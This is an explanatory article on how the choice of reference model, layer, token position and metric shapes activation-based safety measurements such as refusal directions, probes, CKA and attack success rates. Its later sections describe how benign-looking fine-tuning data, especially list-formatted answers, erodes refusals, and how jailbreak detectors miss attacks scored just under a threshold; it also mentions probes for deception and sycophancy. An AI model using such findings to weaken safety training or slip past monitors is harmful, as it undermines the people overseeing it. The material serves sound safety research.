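# How the choice of reference model, layer and token position affects representation-based safety measurements

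## Activations and three ways to measure them

A language model is a trained network that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Some safety measurements use these activations instead of the model's written answers. Researchers use these measurements to estimate whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, whether later training has weakened its refusals, or whether an answer is deceptive.

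A model's answers alone are an uncertain guide to its safety, because they can look safe for many reasons. A refusal may come from a robust internal representation of harm, or from what *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls brittle pattern matching, which a rewording could defeat. Asking the model to explain itself does not reliably show which, because the reasoning it writes down is not always faithful to its internal reasoning (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*).

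Scoring activations needs no generated text, so it is also faster than red teaming, the usual behavioural test. In red teaming, testers send a model attack prompts, let it write full answers, and have a person or a second model judge each one. Lin and colleagues compared their activation score with red teaming on more than 40 models and obtained similar safety rankings with less than 1% of the tokens and running time. Agreement with red-teaming results cannot show that the score catches problems red teaming misses.

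### From a prompt to a grid of vectors

Software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. These vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds something to it, as in the formula that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives for the update:

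$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \Delta^{\text{attention}}_{\ell,t} + \Delta^{\text{feed-forward}}_{\ell,t}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers up to $\ell$ have added. This running total is called the residual stream. An early layer's contribution stays in the total unless another layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

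Below, "activation" means one such vector $h_{\ell,t}$. A prompt of 50 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 1,600 activations, and a researcher has to choose which to use. The choice of token matters because attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector for the third word of a request cannot contain anything about the tenth. Layer conventions also differ. Some authors count from 0 and others from 1, and some take the vector at the start of a layer while others take it at the end. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-layer error in the released Mistral version of a jailbreak detector, where the vectors for new prompts and the stored vectors they are compared with come from places one layer apart.

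### What the chat template adds

A chat model works by continuing a sequence of tokens, so software wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking and where the turn ends. The pattern of markers is called the chat template. The documentation for Meta's *Llama 3.1* gives a sample prompt in which the user asks "What is the capital of France?" The prompt begins with a marker for the start of the text, a header for the system message, two dates, an instruction to be a helpful assistant, an end-of-turn marker and a header for the user. The question comes next, followed by another end-of-turn marker and a header that opens the assistant's reply.

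Much of the safety literature takes its activations from the template tokens that follow the user's request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calls these post-instruction tokens. They are the same for every prompt and come just before the model's first word. *COSMIC* (2025) gives both facts as reasons for using them, because their activations then carry less of the request's subject matter and more of the preparation for an answer.

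Researchers number positions from the end, so −1 is the last token. In Llama 3's template, position −5 is the end-of-turn marker right after the request. Arditi and colleagues found their best direction there for the 8-billion-parameter version. For all four models they tested from Alibaba's Qwen family, the best position was −1. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also uses −1 for Qwen3-8B and −5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

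"The last token" is therefore an incomplete description. *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's widely used model software, describes a setting that adds or omits the opening of the assistant's turn, which changes the last token for many models. The guide also shows that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models tuned from the same base, use different chat markers. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) reports that when researchers subtract a base model's activations from those of its safety-trained version, a difference in chat formatting inflates the apparent number of independent directions in the change by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

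### Mean-difference directions and cosine similarity

Suppose a researcher has two sets of prompts, $A$ (harmful requests, say) and $B$ (harmless ones), and has fixed a layer and a token position. The mean-difference direction is the average activation on $A$ minus the average on $B$:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The harmful prompts give $(3, 1)$ and $(5, 3)$, and the harmless ones give $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 4)$. The averages are $(4, 2)$ and $(1, 3)$, so $r = (3, -1)$.

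The subtraction leaves whatever differs on average between the two sets, which may include topic, length or phrasing as well as harmfulness. Researchers call a mean-difference direction between harmful and harmless requests a refusal direction when they use it as a sign of refusal. Arditi and colleagues built theirs from 128 requests of each kind. Other papers use the same name but compute the direction differently. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) first averages each prompt's activations over several tokens, either the template tokens at the end or the model's whole written reasoning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that one direction is enough to describe refusal.

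To see how far an activation points along such a direction, researchers often use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths. For a new activation $(2, 1)$ and the direction $(3, -1)$, the numerator is $6 - 1 = 5$ and the lengths are $\sqrt{5}$ and $\sqrt{10}$, so the cosine is $5/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.71$, an angle of 45 degrees. An activation ten times as long, $(20, 10)$, gives the same 0.71 because dividing by the lengths removes their effect. The scale runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction), but a high value is not meaningful in itself. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports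 cosines of about 1.000 even for random pairs of words when averaging over all tokens, including the first.

### Linear CKA

Cosine similarity requires two vectors whose entries correspond. This holds within one model, but there is no reason it should hold between two separately trained models because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, one could rotate a model's whole residual stream, and the matrices around it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

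Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing relations among prompts. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it as a way to compare networks. One runs the same $n$ prompts through both models and stacks the activations into two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each prompt. One then subtracts from every column its own average, which is the centering in the name, and computes

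$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. There is an easier way to read this. For each model, write down how similar every prompt is to every other, using the same multiply-and-add as above. That gives an $n$-by-$n$ table per model, and linear CKA is simply the cosine between the two tables, each laid out as one long vector. If both models place the same prompts near each other, the score approaches 1.

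The CKA score stays the same if either set of activations is rotated or multiplied by a single number, and the two models' vectors can have different lengths. Kornblith and colleagues chose not to make the score ignore all other invertible linear changes as well. They proved that such a measure would give the same result for any two full-rank sets of activations once the vectors have at least as many entries as there are prompts. This is normally the case for language models, with a few hundred prompts and vectors of several thousand entries. CKA measures how similar two arrangements of activations are, but it does not measure harm or refusal, so the differences it detects may or may not concern safety.

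### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that learns a property from labelled activations. The usual kind is linear and comes from logistic regression:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 on activations with the property and close to 0 on those without it, leaving the language model unchanged. Tehabsim and colleagues, for instance, trained a probe for malicious prompts on 800 malicious and 800 benign examples, and chose the layer by testing each candidate layer on held-out parts of that set.

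A mean-difference direction $r$ can do the same job without training if we score an activation $h$ by the product $r \cdot h$. Unlike cosine, this score grows with the activation's length, so in the example above $(2, 1)$ gets 5 and $(20, 10)$ gets 50. The directions $r$ and $w$ can capture different content, even when they come from the same data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B to predict when the model would decline to answer for lack of knowledge. The probe's direction corresponded to the words that open such a reply, while the mean-difference direction captured the topic of the question and how current its facts were.

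To measure a property of a long passage, researchers also have to choose how to turn the vectors from its many tokens into one score. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests four methods: taking the mean of the vectors, their maximum, the last vector alone, or a weighted average.

### Ranking, thresholds and attack success rate

Cosines, products and probe outputs are all scores. The standard measure of how well scores separate two groups is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of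 the scores, whereas accuracy also requires a cut-off. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC because no single cut-off suits both a logistic-regression probe and a mean-difference direction.

A deployed monitor needs a threshold for flagging prompts, and its operator can tolerate only so many false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues show how much detection at a threshold can differ from ranking performance. Their probe on Llama-2-7B-chat had an average AUROC of 0.950 over twelve families of jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its refusals). With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 36% of the attacks on average. A threshold set to allow 5% false alarms on curated instructions caught 95% of attacks, but it flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users. Resetting the threshold on real-user prompts reduced detection to 70.5%.

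A detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of attacks but caught only 11.4% of them. Most of the attacks scored just under the threshold, and lowering it enough to raise the false alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught every one of them. A probe's output also can't safely be read as a literal probability. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) consistently rated the stakes of a conversation lower than the GPT-4o judge did.

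Attack success rate (ASR) measures the model's behaviour rather than its activations. It is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, according to some judge. Arditi and colleagues computed it with the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Researchers often check an activation measure against ASR. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), training Qwen3-8B towards a desired arrangement of activations raised a similarity score from 0.060 to 0.24, while ASR on HarmBench fell from 24.2% to 15.1%. When the similarity fell again late in training, ASR rose. But ASR has its own error. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that the HarmBench classifier had marked as harmful, only 3 met their stricter standard of actionable harm.

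### One number, many settings

A reported score is thus a function of several choices at once:

$$\text{score} = f(\text{model},\ \text{layer},\ \text{token position},\ \text{prompts},\ \text{measure})$$

Choosing a model can involve two choices, because the direction or probe may come from a different model (the reference model) than the one being judged (the target model). Layers and token positions add many more options. For Llama-3 8B, 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens gave Arditi and colleagues 160 candidate refusal directions. They tested how removing or adding each direction changed the model's refusals, and chose the most effective one.

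Few papers test many of these options. Bajwa and Poesio observe that studies typically look at a single behaviour, a single way of computing the direction or a single way of combining tokens. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes taking activations at the last token of the user's turn as standard practice. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) lists as a limitation that all its experiments use the same model, layer (15) and source dataset. Exceptions include *Skin-Deep* (2026), which extracts activations with and without the chat template and compares three token positions.

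Bajwa and Poesio's results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show how much one setting can affect a measurement. The best layer for detection was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and 20 for recognising high-stakes situations. With the model, layer and training data held fixed, their logistic-regression probe for deception had an AUROC of 0.722 on new kinds of data when they averaged over tokens and 0.571 when they used only the last token. A reader who saw only the second figure might conclude that the model's activations hold almost no usable sign of deception. Any published score therefore raises the question of how much it reflects the target model and how much it would change under other, equally reasonable settings.

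## What a reference model does, and when two models can be compared

The model's role changes more between studies than the role of any other setting in that formula. A reference model can serve as an encoder, a baseline, the source of a direction or the source of a probe. Each role requires something different of the target model.

### Four roles

An encoder turns texts into activations that a researcher can compare. The researcher might run several training datasets through one encoder to find which is closest to a set of harmful requests. All the activations come from the same model, so their entries correspond automatically. But the conclusion is usually about another model, the one that will learn from the data, and it carries over only if that model groups texts in roughly the same way. The result also depends on the encoder, because one might group texts by topic and another by language.

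A baseline is the model from which researchers measure change. It is usually the checkpoint (saved version) from just before fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) extracts a new refusal direction from every later checkpoint and computes its cosine similarity with the direction from the starting checkpoint. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how far each request's activation has moved. It divides that distance by the distance between the aligned model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, so a value of 1 means the activation has moved as far as those averages are apart. The two methods measure different kinds of drift. As *RefusalGuard* (2026) points out, activations can move away from a fixed refusal geometry, or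 the geometry itself can rotate.

The baseline need not be an ancestor of the target model. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on clean data with a sibling fine-tuned on corrupted data. With either kind of baseline, cosines and distances assume that each entry of the vector has the same meaning in both models. The result is relative to the baseline, so a perfect copy of an unsafe model shows no drift. A model can also show no drift at the measured layer if training changed it elsewhere. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports a cosine of 1.00 at layer 28 for a jailbreak version of Qwen3.5-27B whose training had altered only layers 48 to 63.

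A reference model can also supply a direction for use on other models. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores fine-tuned models by how well their activations align with a refusal direction from the official release. Han and Takahashi write such a direction into the weights of fine-tuned models as a safety patch. These uses multiply the target model's activations by the reference's direction, so the two models need what Huang and colleagues call "compatible hidden-state coordinates". The score in *RAS* is relative to the reference's way of refusing, so a target that refuses just as reliably through a different internal mechanism can score low.

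A frozen probe is trained on the reference model and applied unchanged to the target. Like a borrowed direction, it requires the two models to share coordinates. If its threshold is also used, the target's scores must fall in the same range as the reference's. Its result is relative to the boundary defined by the reference model's labelled examples.

### Rotating a model without changing its answers

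Elhage and colleagues' remark that one could rotate a model's residual stream without changing its behaviour shows what is at stake in these assumptions. Take a toy model whose activations have two entries. A harmful request produces $h = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the direction borrowed from a reference model is $r = (1, 0)$. Both have length 1, so the cosine is simply their product, 0.8. Now rotate the toy model's activations by 90 degrees:

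$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Qh = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$$

Suppose the next layer reads the activation with the weights $(2, 1)$ and gets $1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2$. If we rotate those weights too, they become $(-1, 2)$, and the layer still gets $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$. If we rotate every weight that reads from or writes to the residual stream in this way, the model answers every prompt exactly as before, but the activation's cosine with the borrowed direction changes from 0.8 to −0.6. Anyone who used that cosine as a refusal score would wrongly report that the model's refusals had collapsed.

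A direction extracted from the rotated model would be $(0, 1)$, and its cosine with the rotated activation is again 0.8. But a drift measure that compares the old direction with the new one gives 0, which looks like a complete loss of the original direction.

CKA ignores rotations because they preserve dot products, with $(Qx)\cdot(Qy) = x \cdot y$, so the CKA between the original and the rotated model is 1. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* uses both measures to distinguish a rotation from a change in how the model arranges its inputs.

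A probe trained before the rotation can fail after it, but retraining restores its accuracy. Suppose a harmless request produces $(-0.8, 0.6)$. A probe with the weights $(1, 0)$ scores the harmful request 0.8 and the harmless one −0.8, so it separates them perfectly. After the rotation the two activations are $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$, and the frozen probe scores both −0.6, which is no better than chance. Refitting the probe gives the weights $(0, 1)$, which separate the requests as well as before. If the rotation had been only 10 degrees, the frozen probe would have scored the requests 0.68 and −0.89 and still told them apart.

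### What real normalization layers permit

Real transformers rescale their activations between layers, and this could tie a model to particular axes. The simplest rescaling, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation leaves that size alone, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, built a compression method on this fact and proved the general statement. Choose any orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). With activations written as rows, as in their paper, the changes are

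$$\tilde W_{\text{embed}} = W_{\text{embed}}\,Q, \quad \tilde W_{\text{in}} = Q^\top W_{\text{in}}, \quad \tilde W_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}}\,Q, \quad \tilde W_{\text{head}} = Q^\top W_{\text{head}}$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from the stream and $W_{\text{out}}$ writes to it, in every attention and feed-forward block. Any bias added to the stream is also rotated. The rotated network gives the same outputs as the original. Because every layer adds to the same stream, the same $Q$ must be used from the embeddings to the output head, as *ARO* (2026) stresses.

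Normalization layers in actual models complicate this. RMSNorm layers usually multiply each entry by its own learned factor, and doing so after a rotation generally gives a different result from doing so before it. *QuaRot* (2024) therefore folds these factors into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating. The older LayerNorm also subtracts from each vector the average of its entries. It turns $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 0)$, but if we first rotate $(1, 1)$ by 45 degrees to $(0, 1.41)$, it returns $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The subtraction removes the vector's component along the direction in which all entries are equal, so an arbitrary rotation changes what the layer does. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and the learned factors into those that read from it, which gives an RMSNorm network with the same outputs.

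The thought experiment therefore holds for both kinds of model. However, the LayerNorm conversion itself subtracts the average from every activation in the stream, so CKA between the original and the converted model may not be exactly 1.

Axes can also change in ways other than rotation. Murphy and Brostow (2026) note in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that any invertible change at one layer leaves the network's function unchanged if the following layers undo it. This includes stretching some axes more than others, which does change CKA scores.

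### Parents, descendants and strangers

One objection is that descendants should mostly keep their parent's coordinates, since nobody rotates models. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them a little, and there is no reason to expect it to turn every matrix in the network by the same angle.

The evidence largely supports this. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish true statements from false ones, then applied them to the instruct version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. On all six datasets, the base model's probe came within four percentage points of the accuracy of a probe trained on the instruct model, and on three it was more accurate. It would have failed if the further training had caused a wholesale rotation of the model's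 representations.

Two models can share coordinates without sharing the direction of interest. Du and colleagues' base and instruct models shared coordinates for truthfulness, but the refusal direction did not transfer between them. The instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. It refused 1% when its own refusal direction was removed from its activations, but still refused 95% when the base model's direction was removed instead. Since the coordinates matched for truthfulness, the likeliest explanation is that training changed refusal itself. The base model rarely refused to begin with, declining only 21% of the harmful requests. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds a similar difference in the OLMo models. Removing the direction extracted from the base checkpoint has a negligible effect on refusals, while the directions from the first fine-tuned checkpoint onwards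 align closely with the final model's.

How much a descendant keeps also varies widely. Han and Takahashi compared the refusal directions of public fine-tunes with those of the official instruct models. The cosines ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 for four descendants of Qwen3-1.7B, but from 0.18 to 1.00 for eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family. Five of the Llama models scored 0.86 or more. The other three were the base model (0.40) and two fine-tunes (0.18 and 0.41). At the measured layer, the weights of all three were the same distance from the instruct model's, 18.3%, which suggests that the two fine-tunes descend from the base model, not the instruct model.

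Knowing a model's parent and training data is also not enough to tell whether the two models can be compared. After fine-tuning on the same dataset of harmful requests, the cosine with the parent was 0.98 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B. For several models, changing the layer or the way tokens were pooled shifted the cosine by about 0.5 with no change in behaviour. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction during instruction tuning and found that it shifted most early on, so a short training run does not guarantee that the direction stays close to the parent's.

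Whether two models in the same family can be compared has to be tested. Du and colleagues provide a good template, which is to try the borrowed direction or probe alongside the target model's own, and alongside one for a property that training should not have changed.

Models from different families don't inherit a common starting point, and their vectors often have different numbers of entries. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B have vectors with the same number of entries, and the cosine between their refusal directions is about −0.05, so the directions are nearly at right angles. Both models refuse harmful requests, and this cosine is not evidence that they refuse in different ways, because it reflects the lack of common axes.

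Separately trained models may still arrange their representations similarly. Murphy and Brostow computed, for thousands of words, the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce each word. They fitted a rotation between two models using some of the words, then used it to transfer the vectors for others. Across language models, this recovered 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted rotations on 600 ordinary sentences and used them to move probes between model families. Probes for properties of the prompt lost little performance, but those for sycophancy lost more.

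Such results support comparing model families after someone has fitted and tested a map between them, but not using one family's raw direction on another. The map also becomes part of the reference, and its form determines how directions and probes must be converted. If it doubles the first entry of every activation, a direction $(1, 1)$ that is added to activations becomes $(2, 1)$, but a probe $(1, 1)$ must become $(0.5, 1)$ to give the same scores. The two conversions are the same if the map is a rotation, but not in general, so *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a separate rule for each.

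### Changing the scale or changing the order

Even when two models are comparable, the choice of reference does not always affect the conclusion. Suppose three fine-tunes have raw refusal scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and we report each as a drop from a parent that scores 0.40. The drops are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. With a reference value of 0.25, they would be −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. Changing the reference shifts every drop by the same amount, which could change which models pass a fixed threshold but not their order. Huang and colleagues prove that their calibration also preserves order within a family. It gives every reference model about 97.7 points out of 100 whatever its own ASR, so a reference model's high score is set by convention and does not show that the model is safe.

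Measuring scores relative to each family's own reference can change how models rank. For example, one model might score 0.25 where its family's reference scores 0.30, while a model from another family scores 0.20 where its reference scores 0.10. The first model has the higher raw score, but it is 0.05 below its reference and the second is 0.10 above its own, so the second ranks higher after adjustment.

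Changing the reference can also change how targets rank when the reference supplies a vector rather than just a number. Suppose two targets have average activations $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first scores higher along the direction $(1, 0)$, and the second scores higher along $(0, 1)$. Changing the encoder, baseline or probe source can have this effect, because each determines which differences between targets affect the score.

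*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three versions of Gemma-2-9B trained to refuse: one on example answers, one on examples with written reasoning, and one on pairs of better and worse answers. Their attack success rates on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, were 31.0%, 7.9% and 0.0% respectively. The refusal directions of the example-trained and pair-trained versions were more similar to each other than either was to that of the reasoning-trained version. With the example-trained version as the baseline, the pair-trained version therefore shows less drift than the reasoning-trained one. With the reasoning-trained version as the baseline, that version has no drift and the other two are the outliers. Neither ranking matches the order of the attack success rates, and the two versions with the most similar directions had the lowest and highest rates.

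## Comparing training datasets by cosine similarity

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked whether safety training loses its effect faster when the new data resemble the safety-training data. They measured similarity with an encoder, so their answer depends on that reference model as well as on the models they fine-tuned.

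### Ranking safety examples by average cosine

Companies rarely publish the safety data behind their chat models, so Hsiung and colleagues trained their own models. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on 52,000 conversations from UltraChat, a general chat dataset, mixed with safety examples. The safety examples paired 7,774 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset with answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-trained version of the same model.

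Their encoder was a Llama 2 model that they had fine-tuned on UltraChat without any safety examples. From each question and answer they took a single activation, the final hidden state (the vector after the last layer) at the last token of the answer. They then compared every safety example with the downstream dataset, meaning the data for the later fine-tuning. If $s$ is the activation of a safety example and $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are those of the downstream examples, its score is the average cosine:

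$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos(s, d_j) = \frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}\cdot\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{d_j}{\lVert d_j\rVert}\right)$$

The bracketed term on the right is one fixed vector, so the method ranks all the safety examples by how closely they point in the average direction of the downstream dataset. If that dataset mixes recipes, poems and code, its average may resemble none of them.

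Hsiung and colleagues built high-similarity subsets from the 1,000 or 5,000 highest-scoring safety examples, low-similarity subsets from the same number of lowest-scoring ones, and random subsets of both sizes. There are only 7,774 safety examples, so the high- and low-similarity subsets of 5,000 must share at least 2,226 of them, or about 45% of each subset, which limits how different they can be. The high- and low-similarity subsets of 1,000 don't overlap, so comparing them is the cleaner test.

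Each of the four downstream datasets had its own high- and low-similarity subsets. Pure Bad consists of 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and List of 100 harmless questions with answers in list form. Alpaca has 52,000 general instructions with answers, and SAMSum has 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. After fine-tuning, Hsiung and colleagues gave each model the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Their harmfulness score is the percentage of answers that a moderation model classified as unsafe, so it is a kind of ASR.

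### Harmfulness before and after fine-tuning

Some results fit the hypothesis well. For Llama-2-13B with 5,000 safety examples, the harmfulness score after fine-tuning on SAMSum was 80.33% with the high-similarity subset, 76.33% with the random subset and 70.00% with the low-similarity subset.

Other results do not fit the expectation that the high-similarity model does worst. For Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples, the low-similarity model did worst after fine-tuning on Pure Bad, scoring 69.67% against 67.00% for the high-similarity model. With 1,000 safety examples and fine-tuning on Alpaca, the random subset did worst, at 56.33% against 48.33% for high similarity and 45.33% for low. Hsiung and colleagues tested four models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B), and the random subset did worst in five of the eight Alpaca comparisons. For Llama-2-13B, all three versions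 trained with 1,000 safety examples were more harmful after fine-tuning on Alpaca than a version trained with none.

Comparing the high- and low-similarity subsets gives much more consistent results. Across four models, four downstream datasets and two subset sizes, the low-similarity model had the lower score in 31 of 32 cases. The largest gap was 20 points, for Gemma-2-2B on SAMSum.

But the low-similarity model may have been safer before fine-tuning, so a lower score afterwards does not show that its safety declined more slowly. Hsiung and colleagues report the scores before fine-tuning as averages over the four downstream datasets, so the fair comparison is with the average score after fine-tuning. The table gives the high-similarity score minus the low-similarity score, in percentage points.

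| Model | Safety examples | Gap before fine-tuning | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5,000 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5,000 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,000 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 | 7.0 | 2.8 |

The average gap over the eight rows is 4.5 points before fine-tuning and 6.0 after. Fine-tuning widened the gap in five rows and narrowed it in three. Most of the difference existed before fine-tuning, which suggests that the low-similarity subsets were better safety training data. However, fine-tuning pushes all the scores up towards the same high range, which would normally shrink an existing gap, so the figures do not rule out a difference in durability.

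Llama-2-7B gives the clearest evidence for durability because its high- and low-similarity models started out almost equal. Hsiung and colleagues also tested two defences on this model, both of which mix some safety examples into the downstream data. The low-similarity model did better in all 16 comparisons that used a defence. On List, with 5,000 safety examples and the simpler defence, it scored 58.67%, compared with 69.67% for the high-similarity model (lower is better).

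### A safety-trained encoder and harmful anchors

Hsiung and colleagues adapted their method from *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024), which used it to find the harmless-looking examples that do the most damage in fine-tuning. He, Xia and Henderson therefore ranked the downstream data instead of the safety data, by cosine similarity to "anchors", which by default were 10 requests about illegal activities with harmful answers. Their encoder was Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model that was also the first one they fine-tuned. Both groups used the final hidden state at the last token of the answer.

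The method worked very well on Alpaca. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 examples closest to the anchors raised its ASR from 0% to 71.0%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples. The figures for Dolly, another instruction dataset, were 31.8% and 8.2%. The ranking was reversed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the 100 closest examples led to an ASR of 18.3% and the 100 most distant to 47.3%.

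The encoder may have been matching format, since the top Alpaca examples all had answers written as lists or bullet points, such as five tips for staying positive. He and colleagues then rewrote the answers of 100 random examples as lists, and the ASR after fine-tuning rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. List format alone raises the ASR, so an encoder that groups texts by format would find damaging examples in Alpaca without detecting harm. Format would give it little basis for selecting examples in GSM8K, where they are much more alike in form.

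A preliminary experiment by Hsiung and colleagues also suggests that format matters. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat to sort Alpaca into 20 clusters, then fine-tuned on 100 random examples from a cluster of lists. These examples were chosen without anchors, yet fine-tuning on them did more damage than fine-tuning on the 100 examples closest to harmful anchors. The study's List dataset comes from this cluster, so one of its downstream datasets was built with a safety-trained encoder, while the study ranked its safety data with an encoder that had no safety training. The June 2025 version does not compare the two encoders, different layers or different token positions.

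He and colleagues come closest to testing whether another encoder would have picked other examples, by using their Alpaca selection on models other than the encoder. Compared with random examples, the selected ones raised ASR by 58 points in the encoder itself, Llama-2-7B-Chat, 43 in the 13B version, 31 in Llama-3-8B and 15 in Gemma-7B. The selection is therefore useful across model families, but less so the further the target is from the encoder. Selection with Gemma-7B as the encoder may have produced different examples, or Gemma-7B may react less to the same ones. He and colleagues did not run that selection, so their results can't separate the two explanations. On Dolly, however, the selection harmed the 13B model more (63.1%) than the encoder (31.8%).

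The Gemma results of Hsiung and colleagues leave the same question open. They name only the Llama 2 encoder and do not state whether it also ranked the safety data for the Gemma models. If it did, the results are good evidence that a Llama ranking can be useful for another model family. If they trained a Gemma encoder instead, the results are good evidence that two different encoders can perform similarly.

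He and colleagues also measured how much such scores vary by chance, repeating each fine-tuning run with five random seeds. The standard deviation was 2.0 points for the top Alpaca examples, 8.6 for random ones and 9.2 for all of Alpaca. Hsiung and colleagues report one score per condition, with no measure of spread. Their training setup was different, but if their scores vary by a similar amount, the 2.67-point reversal on Pure Bad could easily be due to chance. So could many of the gaps that agree with their hypothesis, which makes the overall count of 31 out of 32 stronger evidence than any single gap.

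### How a shared vector distorts cosine

A ranking by raw cosine is also doubtful because a large component shared by two vectors can bring their cosine close to 1. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have a cosine of 0. Adding $(10, 10)$ to both gives $(11, 10)$ and $(10, 11)$, which have a cosine of $220/221 \approx 0.995$. The difference between the two vectors is unchanged, but the part they share now makes up nearly all of their length.

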